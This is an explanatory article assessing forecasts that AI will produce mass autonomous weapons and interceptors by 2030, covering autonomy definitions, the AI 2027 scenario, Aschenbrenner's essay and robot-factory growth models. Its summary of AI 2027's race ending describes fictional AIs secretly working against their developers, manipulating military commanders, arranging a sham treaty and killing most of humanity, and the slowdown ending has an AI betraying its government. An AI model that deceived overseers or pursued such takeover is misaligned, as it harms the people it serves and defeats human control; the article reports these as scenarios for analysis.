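# Fast-takeoff forecasts for military AI and autonomous weapons by 2030

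## What a fast takeoff in military AI would mean

Fast-takeoff forecasts for military AI are predictions that rapid gains in artificial intelligence (AI) will lead armed forces to field large numbers of autonomous weapons, and interceptors to stop them, before the end of 2030. Forecasters disagree about what would drive this build-up. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research, pass human ability within a few years and give the leading country an advantage that no rival can match. Others expect the decisive change to come in factories, where robots would build more robots and then more weapons. A third group thinks present-day AI is good enough and expects huge numbers of cheap drones and interceptors without another breakthrough. Sceptics reply that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, however good it is, and will do the same with AI.

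### Takeoff and diffusion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster.

Writers define a fast takeoff differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, a US research organisation, compares their definitions. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked it.) In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for a takeoff lasting minutes to days and "moderate" for one lasting months to years. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano measured takeoff by economic output. In his slow takeoff,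 output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year, which would still be extremely quick by historical standards. Armed forces plan major weapons over decades, so in the military debate a takeoff of months or a few years is fast, even though Bostrom would call it moderate.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from invention into wide, effective use. Sarma and colleagues treat it separately from takeoff and divide the path from takeoff to diffusion into stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Organisations then work it into products and routines, and it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security only later. The gaps between stages can be long. American manufacturers, for example, began to electrify two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector.

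AI capabilities can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because different things limit each. Progress in the laboratory is limited by computing power, data and ideas, while the limits on adoption include regulation, liability, retraining and physical infrastructure, which don't improve just because a model does. An AI researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Some analysts find fast progress with slow adoption particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until somebody decided to use it.

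Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that past gaps will recur with AI, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and a sufficiently capable AI might help organisations overcome the obstacles to using it. The ChatGPT figure is weak evidence about weapons, though, because armed forces have to test weapons under fire, buy them in bulk and train troops to use them, none of which a website requires. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, reports a similar point from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. He compared an unprepared military to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut, because he thinks AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how they assimilate it.

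### How autonomous a weapon is

In October 2026, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They define this as how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it. Public debate tends to treat autonomy as something a weapon either has or lacks, a test that includes too many weapons. Even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it, as the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde observed in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*.

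Remotely piloted drones are at the low end of the autonomy scale. A pilot on the ground watches the drone's camera feed, steers it and decides when it strikes. Software may steady the flight or pick out objects on the screen, but the pilot keeps control throughout.

A semi-autonomous weapon automates more of the work but engages only targets that a human has selected. The Switchblade 600, for example, is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that can wait in the air while its operator looks for a target. Early versions could keep pursuing a selected target even after losing the data link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Armies want this largely because of jamming. Horowitz, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, described Ukrainian weapons that finish the last kilometre alone when jamming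 cuts the link, and said they may carry a library of permitted targets. Such a library starts to blur the category, because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), its directive on autonomy in weapons, lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a particular formation of tanks but not a whole model of tank.

An operator-supervised weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recounts that the US Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Phalanx gun have been in service for decades, and that both can engage targets under defined conditions without a human firing each shot. The Department of Defense counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous because the operator can intervene but does not have to.

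At the high end of autonomy, a weapon picks its own target without human supervision. Israel's Harpy drone could arguably do this in the early 1990s, though only against radar emitters. More recently, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* cites a New York Times investigation that found that operators had directed the drone towards the station, and that onboard software then appeared to choose the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence is wreckage examined by Ukrainian commanders, investigators and drone experts, so it comes largely from one side of the war, and the software's role is partly inferred.

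The case also shows why the degree of discretion matters. If people chose the petrol station and the software chose the tanks, the software had little discretion. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) says the operators sent the drone only towards "the area", which would leave the software much more discretion.

The number of autonomous weapons in 2030 will depend partly on whether the count includes weapons that can attack without human approval but aren't allowed to. The US company Anduril makes Altius drones that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on whether to engage, Just Security notes. A UN expert group agreed in September 2026 on a description of lethal autonomous weapons that covers systems "capable of" selecting and engaging a target without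 an operator's intervention. The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this phrase broadens the scope considerably. A count based on capability might include an Altius even if a person approves every strike, while a count based on actual use would not and could be far smaller, depending on what the rules on human judgment allow. The UN description also applies only where an engagement results in loss of life, so on a plain reading it excludes even a fully autonomous interceptor that destroys an unpiloted drone.

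The American labels may also change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A behavioural definition is steadier for forecasting. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human action. Software that recommends targets to a commander does not meet this definition. Horowitz and Kahn class it as decision support because people still decide which targets to pass on to the weapons' operators.

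### From better AI to military advantage

A fast forecast needs five things to happen, each building on the one before:

1. AI gains: AI systems become much better at work that bears on war, such as research, planning or recognising objects in poor conditions.
2. Weapon design: engineers, or AI systems, turn those gains into a weapon that works. Its software has to run on the weapon's onboard compute, the processing power that it can carry within limits of size, weight and battery.
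3. Mass production: factories build the weapon in large numbers at a price the buyer can bear.
4. Fielding: armed forces put the weapon into operational use. The Pentagon's definition leaves out tests, exercises and experiments, so a successful demonstration does not count.
5. Military advantage: the weapon changes what its owner can achieve against an enemy who is also arming and adapting.

Forecasters who start from automated AI research, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, emphasize AI gains and expect a large enough lead in AI to speed up all later development. Pruet and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. Ten years later the field would have advanced by a century at the old rate, and the missile submarines on which several nuclear powers rely might no longer be hard to find. Even with the speed-up in place by 2030,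 the shock in this example comes around 2040. The lag could be shorter for drones, which are much simpler than submarine detection. But for weapons, including drones, Horowitz and Kahn think onboard AI needs narrow, well-bounded functions, and they do not yet see what a large language model would add.

The robot-factory forecast depends most on mass production, and especially on the robot doubling time, which is how long an automated industry takes to double its stock of robots and other productive machines. Small differences in doubling time greatly change how many machines exist by a fixed deadline. Over four years, a stock that doubles every year grows sixteenfold, while one that doubles every two years grows fourfold. The forecast also depends on AI improving enough to run the machines and on governments turning enough of the output into weapons.

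Those who expect mass drones and interceptors from present-day AI assume that the necessary AI gains have already been made, so their forecast depends on mass production and fielding. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar argument on 30 September 2026, when he said that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision strike. He was evidently using "superintelligence" for something that exists today, which is not how AI forecasters use it. The same report cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine. That is good evidence that large numbers of drones matter, but much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the estimate does not separate them from drones with human pilots. This group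 also has to explain what happens to the advantage of mass drones once the other side has cheap interceptors.

The sceptics mainly question fielding, and one version of their case lists eight barriers to adoption. They can accept rapid AI gains, even a fast takeoff, and still reject the military forecast, because it fails if any one of the steps it depends on fails.

### What "by 2030" leaves

"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. The later deadline, 31 December 2030, gives forecasters more time and is the fairer test. It falls about 49 months after the start of December 2026.

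The Pentagon's plans give some idea of what could be done by the end of 2030. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and his order set a target of 1 October 2027 for it, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which noted that the command was still a concept. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had issued guidance with deadlines for firming up the plan. If they meet the 2027 target, 39 months will remain before the end of 2030. The US Army wants to speed up fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, reconnaissance systems and other equipment by fiscal year 2028. That fiscal year ends in September 2028, which would leave 27 months to get from a first unit in service to weapons in large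 numbers.

Armed forces can buy drones without setting up a command, and countries at war move faster. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and engage targets by itself, as early as February 2025. Even so, Gulf News carried an AFP report in November 2026 that such weapons were not yet widely used.

The schedule is even tighter for anyone who expects superintelligence to come first. If it arrived at the end of 2028, only two years would remain for design, production and fielding.

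### Scenarios, medians and probabilities

People often quote scenarios and other kinds of claim as if they were all forecasts. A scenario, such as *AI 2027*, traces one possible path in detail. That title does not mean its authors thought 2027 more likely than not. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true exactly as written. A scenario can still be worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues compare such preparation to planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials do without first agreeing on how likely the war is.

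A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster, or a group in aggregate, thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for artificial general intelligence, under an easier definition than many, was about 2033 in early 2026. A median of 2047 is compatible with either a substantial chance of arrival by 2030 or almost none, depending on the rest of the distribution. Both forecasts also cover only advances in AI, not weapons production, military adoption or the actions of adversaries.

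A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a one-in-ten chance that some country fields a million autonomous weapons by 31 December 2030. Military forecasts need to take this form, and they can be built from the five links. If, for illustration, each link has an 80 per cent chance of holding in time, provided that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. A forecaster who takes the AI gains as given has four links left and gets about 41 per cent.

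This arithmetic is easy to misuse, because a sceptic can make almost any outcome look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest chance of failure. The usual mistake is to judge the later steps as if the earlier ones had not happened. If superintelligence exists, designing a drone and running a factory have probably become easier too.

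## The forecast that automated AI research leads to military dominance

Some forecasters expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over completely. They argue that whoever automates it first will soon lead in every other technology, including weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) presents a similar argument as a story that runs to 2030, mostly month by month.

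Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, had written an earlier scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. By his team's account, he got many things wrong in it but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people. The leading American company in the scenario is the fictional OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company is the fictional DeepCent.

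### From automated coding to superintelligence

The forecast depends on the AI research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI algorithms improve with AI help than with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

The multiplier covers every part of research, including waiting for experiments to finish, so it rises much more slowly than the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an AI coder, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier is still only 4, because experiments need computing power and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

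The multiplier also measures only progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which in their forecast keeps growing at its normal rate. When the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, AI as a whole therefore improves only about five times faster than usual.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | AI research multiplier |
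|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps human researchers, mainly with coding | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 4 |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all the intellectual work in AI research | 25 |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 |
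| December 2027 | Superintelligence: is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 |

(The last two multipliers come from *AI 2027*'s summary page.)

The team dated the milestones by estimating how long human researchers alone would need to go from each one to the next, then shortening that interval according to how much AI would be helping by then. The speedup from AI grows with each milestone, so the intervals shrink from five months to three and then to one.

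The forecast's starting date, March 2027, comes from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by the time a skilled human would take. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the doubling kept getting faster, AI would by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80 per cent reliability. The date depends on this further acceleration, and the forecasters say they are very uncertain about what length of task a superhuman coder would have to manage.

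The team trusts its forecast much less beyond 2026. Until then it could mostly extrapolate existing trends, but from 2027 the forecast has AI speeding up its own development, so small errors compound. The progress forecast for 2027 could plausibly take five times as long, or a fifth of the time.

### The balance in August 2027

In the scenario, by August 2027 American companies own 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent. China has 10 per cent, nearly all of it working for DeepCent. DeepCent has been building on a model that Chinese spies and hackers stole from OpenBrain in February, and is now two months behind. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10.

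At a multiplier of 25, even a two-month lead, which is short by military standards, equals 50 months of ordinary algorithmic research, or a little over four years. Computing power doesn't speed up in the same way, so the lead in overall AI progress is smaller, at about two years at the old pace. The gap also grows, because each further month adds 25 months of research for the leader and ten for the other side.

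Officials on both sides make roughly this calculation and are alarmed. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless against cyberattack. The White House draws up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones. Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, where a single manufacturer makes over 80 per cent of American AI chips. The scenario therefore includes a risk of war in 2027, before anyone has built a new weapon.

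### The arms build-up in the two endings

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Department of Defense is buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow it down. A sceptic could expect the same delay, and it fits the real Pentagon, where officials were still setting planning deadlines for an autonomous warfare command that December. Military adoption in the scenario accelerates in 2028, when the generals have superhuman AI to advise them.

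The scenario splits into two endings in October 2027, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is working against them. In the race ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

By mid-2028 Agent-5 has convinced American commanders that China is building drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and preparing an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist whatever China could produce within a few months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing.

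Both governments then create special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations and let AI plan production. Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones as they build the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. If the zones had to supply themselves, the number of robots would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time. *AI 2027* has factories converting to new products about five times faster than they did in the Second World War, and calls this a reasonable guess with a million superintelligences in charge of the work.

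In 2029 both countries have lethal drones the size of insects, bird-sized drones that hunt them, new intercontinental missiles and new interceptors to shoot those missiles down. The AIs then propose a treaty under which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor. The treaty is a sham, because the successor serves the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030 the successor kills most of humanity with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors.

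The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* begins with a 6–4 vote to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read, and loses its lead. The President then has five competing American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. By February 2028, AI multiplies the pace of OpenBrain's research by 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent. OpenBrain's model gives the President three options: hold back, negotiate, or race for an advantage large enough to crush China, and he chooses to race.

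In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, by which time OpenBrain has started to convert car factories. The United States builds about a million cars a month, and the team estimates that a tenth of its car factories could make 100,000 robots a month instead. Output of all the new types of robot is projected to reach a million a month by mid-year. The Pentagon has first claim on them, but most go to factories and construction sites. Many of the rest are drones and missiles. The resulting robot army is much smaller than human armies but much more advanced.

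The two countries sign a treaty in July 2028, again negotiated by their AIs, and the arms build-up slows over the summer. Around 2030, China's AI betrays its government and helps protesters carry out a bloodless coup, supported by drones.

Both endings of *AI 2027* give a figure of a million robots a month, but neither gives a total for weapons. A note to the race ending suggests perhaps a few thousand undersea drones would be needed to track enemy nuclear submarines. In the race ending, most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and consumer goods take part of the rest. If one robot in ten were a weapon (a share chosen only for illustration), the zones would make 1.2 million weapons a year. The million is probably best read as an order of magnitude, since the slowdown ending projects it for the middle of 2028, while the race ending reports it at the end of that year despite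 reaching superintelligence four months earlier.

The scenario covers interceptors even more briefly, in a few lines, without giving their cost or how many drones they stop. Readers therefore can't use it to judge whether drones or interceptors would win.

The American lead does not win a war in either ending of *AI 2027*. The scenario's summary concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage, leaving its rivals to choose between war, a deal and effective surrender. This is close to what AI forecasters call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. But both endings involve a deal. In the slowdown ending, the stronger American position brings better terms, and the American AI gets most of the resources in space and a free hand on Earth. The scenario assumes that the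 lead would have won a war, but none of its events test this.

### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner focuses less on dates than on why a technological lead would decide a war. His first example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly as many troops on the ground as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in fairly ordinary things, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust.

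He then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who might make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. At that rate, each calendar year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30, which is the coalition's lead over Iraq. His comparison depends on that tenfold speed-up, which Pruet and colleagues also assumed in their example of undersea sensing.

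The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of a few decades can overcome greater numbers, but weaker evidence about a lead in AI. The coalition's advantage was in weapons it had already built and trained people to use, and it had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began. A country that gained 20 years of military research in two years would still have to build the resulting weapons and put them into service, while its rival did the same with its own technology.

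Aschenbrenner recognises this gap and argues that factories would close it. Once AI can control robots well, he expects labour to become fully automated, economies to grow by tens of per cent a year and robot factories to multiply. The leader would then have a vast arsenal as well as better technology, and he suggests "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". He gives no calculation or date for either figure. He acknowledges "the many frictions that could slow things down" but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require anything miraculous, and that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

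He also describes a much faster route to dominance, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months. A lead of months might then be enough, because even without an industrial boom, superhuman hackers could shut down an opponent's forces and a limited number of drones could threaten its leaders. He thinks the side with this advantage could probably also destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used.

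Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that America will stay ahead. He expects American algorithms to help as much as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but only if China doesn't steal them, and in 2024 he thought lab security was so weak that theft would be trivially easy. He also thinks China could make adequate chips and could build power stations faster than the United States. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence will become America's "most important national defense project".

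*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later review of the dated claims in Aschenbrenner's essay, finds the essay more convincing on trends in computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, do not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner expected. This matters for the military argument because governments would have to decide to turn an AI lead into weapons. But this is one blogger's assessment, and a government might well respond differently once it believed that superintelligence was close.

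Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo's team disagree about the value of a lead in AI. Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead by years, partly so that they can use some of that time to work on safety. He considers a treaty too fragile, because either side could abandon it and race to superintelligence. Both endings of *AI 2027* include a treaty, and in the race ending Americans gain nothing from their country's lead because their AI pursues its own goals. Dubach also notes that Aschenbrenner's plan requires AI that people can control, and thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened Aschenbrenner's case for optimism.

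### Why a small lead in AI would grow

The forecasts give the same reason why a small lead would grow. The leader uses its AI to do AI research, so a better model immediately speeds up work on the next one. The same AI can design weapons, run factories and slow the rival down by breaking into its computers. In the slowdown ending, American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent by February 2028.

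How far the lead grows depends partly on how soon researchers run out of improvements to find. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that a higher multiplier brings a project to this limit sooner but does not move the limit. If human researchers would take five to ten years to use up the available improvements, OpenBrain, with its multiplier of 25, would need about two and a half to five months, and DeepCent, with its multiplier of 10, would need six to twelve. If both started level, OpenBrain would reach the limit roughly four to seven months before DeepCent caught up. That might be long enough for a devastating cyberattack, but it is very little time to design, build and field an arsenal.

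In the scenario, Agent-4 soon reaches the limits of its own design, but it gets around them by working out how its own mind functions and building Agent-5 on different principles, with much more room to improve. A lead lasts only if such breakthroughs keep coming and the rival is slow to find or steal them. Even in the scenario, the lead doesn't always widen much. After the American companies merge their projects, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent but a multiplier only a third higher.

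A lead in AI could turn into a lead in weapons through hacking or mass production. Hacking could do it within months and would involve few autonomous weapons or interceptors. Mass production would involve many, but it takes long enough for the other side to start building too. In the race ending, both sides have huge arsenals in 2029. Two closely matched rivals would have strong reasons to build autonomous weapons, so the forecast that large numbers will exist by 2030 is somewhat easier to defend than the forecast that one country will dominate with them.

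### How the dates have moved

The title *AI 2027* has caused much confusion, and in November 2025 the team added a note to clarify it. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still give later years a combined 70 per cent. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 at publication, after allowing for factors outside the team's model.

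In July 2025 the team revised the model, which moved its median forecast for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, though they still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph of AI capabilities after they found that they had drawn the original curve incorrectly. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, close to the pace METR had already reported for 2024 onwards. On this reading the fast trend has continued, which many sceptics did not expect, but it hasn't accelerated as a superhuman coder in March 2027 seemed to require.

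A delay of a year or two matters little to the argument about superintelligence but a lot to a forecast with a deadline of 31 December 2030. In the race ending, production reaches a million robots a month 21 months after the superhuman coder arrives. At that pace, reaching the same output by the deadline would require a superhuman coder by about March 2029. In the slowdown ending, the first drones and missiles appear 14 months after the superhuman coder, so the coder could arrive as late as October 2029. Lifland's 2030 median falls after both dates. Taken at face value, it makes mass autonomous weapons by the deadline through this route less likely than not, though far from negligible.

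The takeoff could be slower than forecast as well as start later. If the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence took five times as long, which the team thinks plausible, a superhuman coder that arrived in March 2027 would lead to superintelligence only in December 2030. Weapons that depended on superintelligence would then miss the 2030 deadline. If the takeoff were five times faster, the nine months would shrink to less than two, and factories would account for nearly all the remaining delay.

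The team has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, this time to propose what governments should do. In their introduction to a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that in the scenario the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040. The date is that late because the plan is meant to prevent superintelligence from arriving within the next few years, not because Kokotajlo has concluded that AI will naturally develop that slowly. Even with the agreement in force, only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

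## The forecast that robot factories multiply weapons output

Some forecasters expect AI to change the balance of power mainly through factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more and better robots, which then build more factories. The loop would make food, housing, medicine and weapons cheap. Davidson and Hadshar, who work at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, think that if the loop ran fast, a country that led in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. They call their paper a rough research note, and it does not estimate how many weapons would result.

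Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to speed up AI research, and to progress more slowly than that research does. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and data on how people do it is expensive to collect. Robots are also harder to multiply than software. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but making millions of robots would take years even after the design was perfected.

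### The three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. The AI could also redesign production lines and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar put this stage first because it doesn't need better robots. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold.

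| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2x | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2x | People whose desk jobs AI has taken over move into physical work |
| All three together | About 10x | The factors multiply to 12, which the authors round to 10 |

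The tenfold estimate seems high. Top firms are presumably more productive partly because they hire better workers, so multiplying the first two factors may count some of the gain twice. Doubling the number of workers would also double output only if the number of machines doubled too. Davidson and Hadshar do allow for old equipment in their figure for firms, because AI could not quickly replace it.

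Even so, this stage could matter more for weapons by 2030 than the robots do. A tenfold gain is larger than the eightfold gain from three doublings of a robot stock, and a government could start pursuing it with the factories and workers it already has. Its pace would depend on regulation and on whether workers tolerated constant supervision.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work too. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the network as a whole could make everything in it, including the robots, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoid, because today's equipment suits human bodies. Later robots could have other shapes.

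The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to keep shrinking once larger robots can't work any faster.

### How long robots would take to double

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that it would double in about a year if abundant AI were running today's physical technology.

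The forecast's preferred method compares the value of factories' physical capital, such as buildings and machines, with the value they add each year. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). The forecast then assumes that better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

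The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another one. A simple calculation gives five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this to between one and two years to account for factors it omits, then suggest that replacing expensive human planners and engineers with AI might halve that time. They give this method less weight.

Neither method is precise, and the paper gives two different estimates of the doubling time, about a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

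Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from much more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. He assumes that robots and chips replace human labour, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow by reinvesting its output. With production methods from 2017 and no new inventions, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction delays. In the more technical *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months, partly because a fast-growing economy would do better with cheap equipment that wears out sooner.

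Binder's work supports the one-year estimate, but less strongly than a fully independent check would. Davidson and Hadshar credit him with helping to suggest their preferred method, and both calculations rely on data from the American economy, which has not been automated. Other models give slower growth. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the research group Epoch AI found that in a standard economic model, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each would make output grow by 30 per cent a year, doubling it in about 2.6 years.

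Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of robots to double faster as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a certain number of times. This takes about three doublings for the economy as a whole and has taken far fewer for computer chips. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the stock grows twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data for robots and guess that the stock would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

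### What could happen before the end of 2030

If a stock of robots starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, its size after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

If the stock doubles every year from January 2028, T is 1 and t is 3 at the end of 2030, so the stock grows by 2³, or eightfold. The table gives the growth by then for other cases.

| Doubling begins | Every two years | Every year | Every six months |
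|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2.8x | 8x | 64x |
| January 2029 | 2x | 4x | 16x |
| January 2030 | 1.4x | 2x | 4x |

A two-year delay therefore cuts the result by a factor of four if doubling takes a year, and by a factor of 16 if it takes six months. These growth rates apply once robots can do nearly all the work of making more robots, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to happen some time after AI can do the thinking.

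Learning from experience helps much more with an early start. If the doubling time begins at one year and shrinks smoothly, halving after every three doublings, it is 2^(−n/3) years after n doublings. A stock that started growing in January 2028 would then be about 35 times as large by the end of 2030, compared with eight times if the doubling time stayed at one year. With a start in January 2030, it would be 2.2 times as large, compared with twice.

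The eventual speed limit makes no difference in either case. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots might one day double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. They also calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. But in the 35-fold case, robots would still take nearly four months to double at the end of 2030. The limit would matter by then only if robots were near the optimistic end of Davidson and Hadshar's range. Growth would have to begin by about the middle of 2029 if costs halved after every doubling, or by early 2028 if they halved after every two doublings. These dates also assume that new factories could open as fast as the learning curve required.

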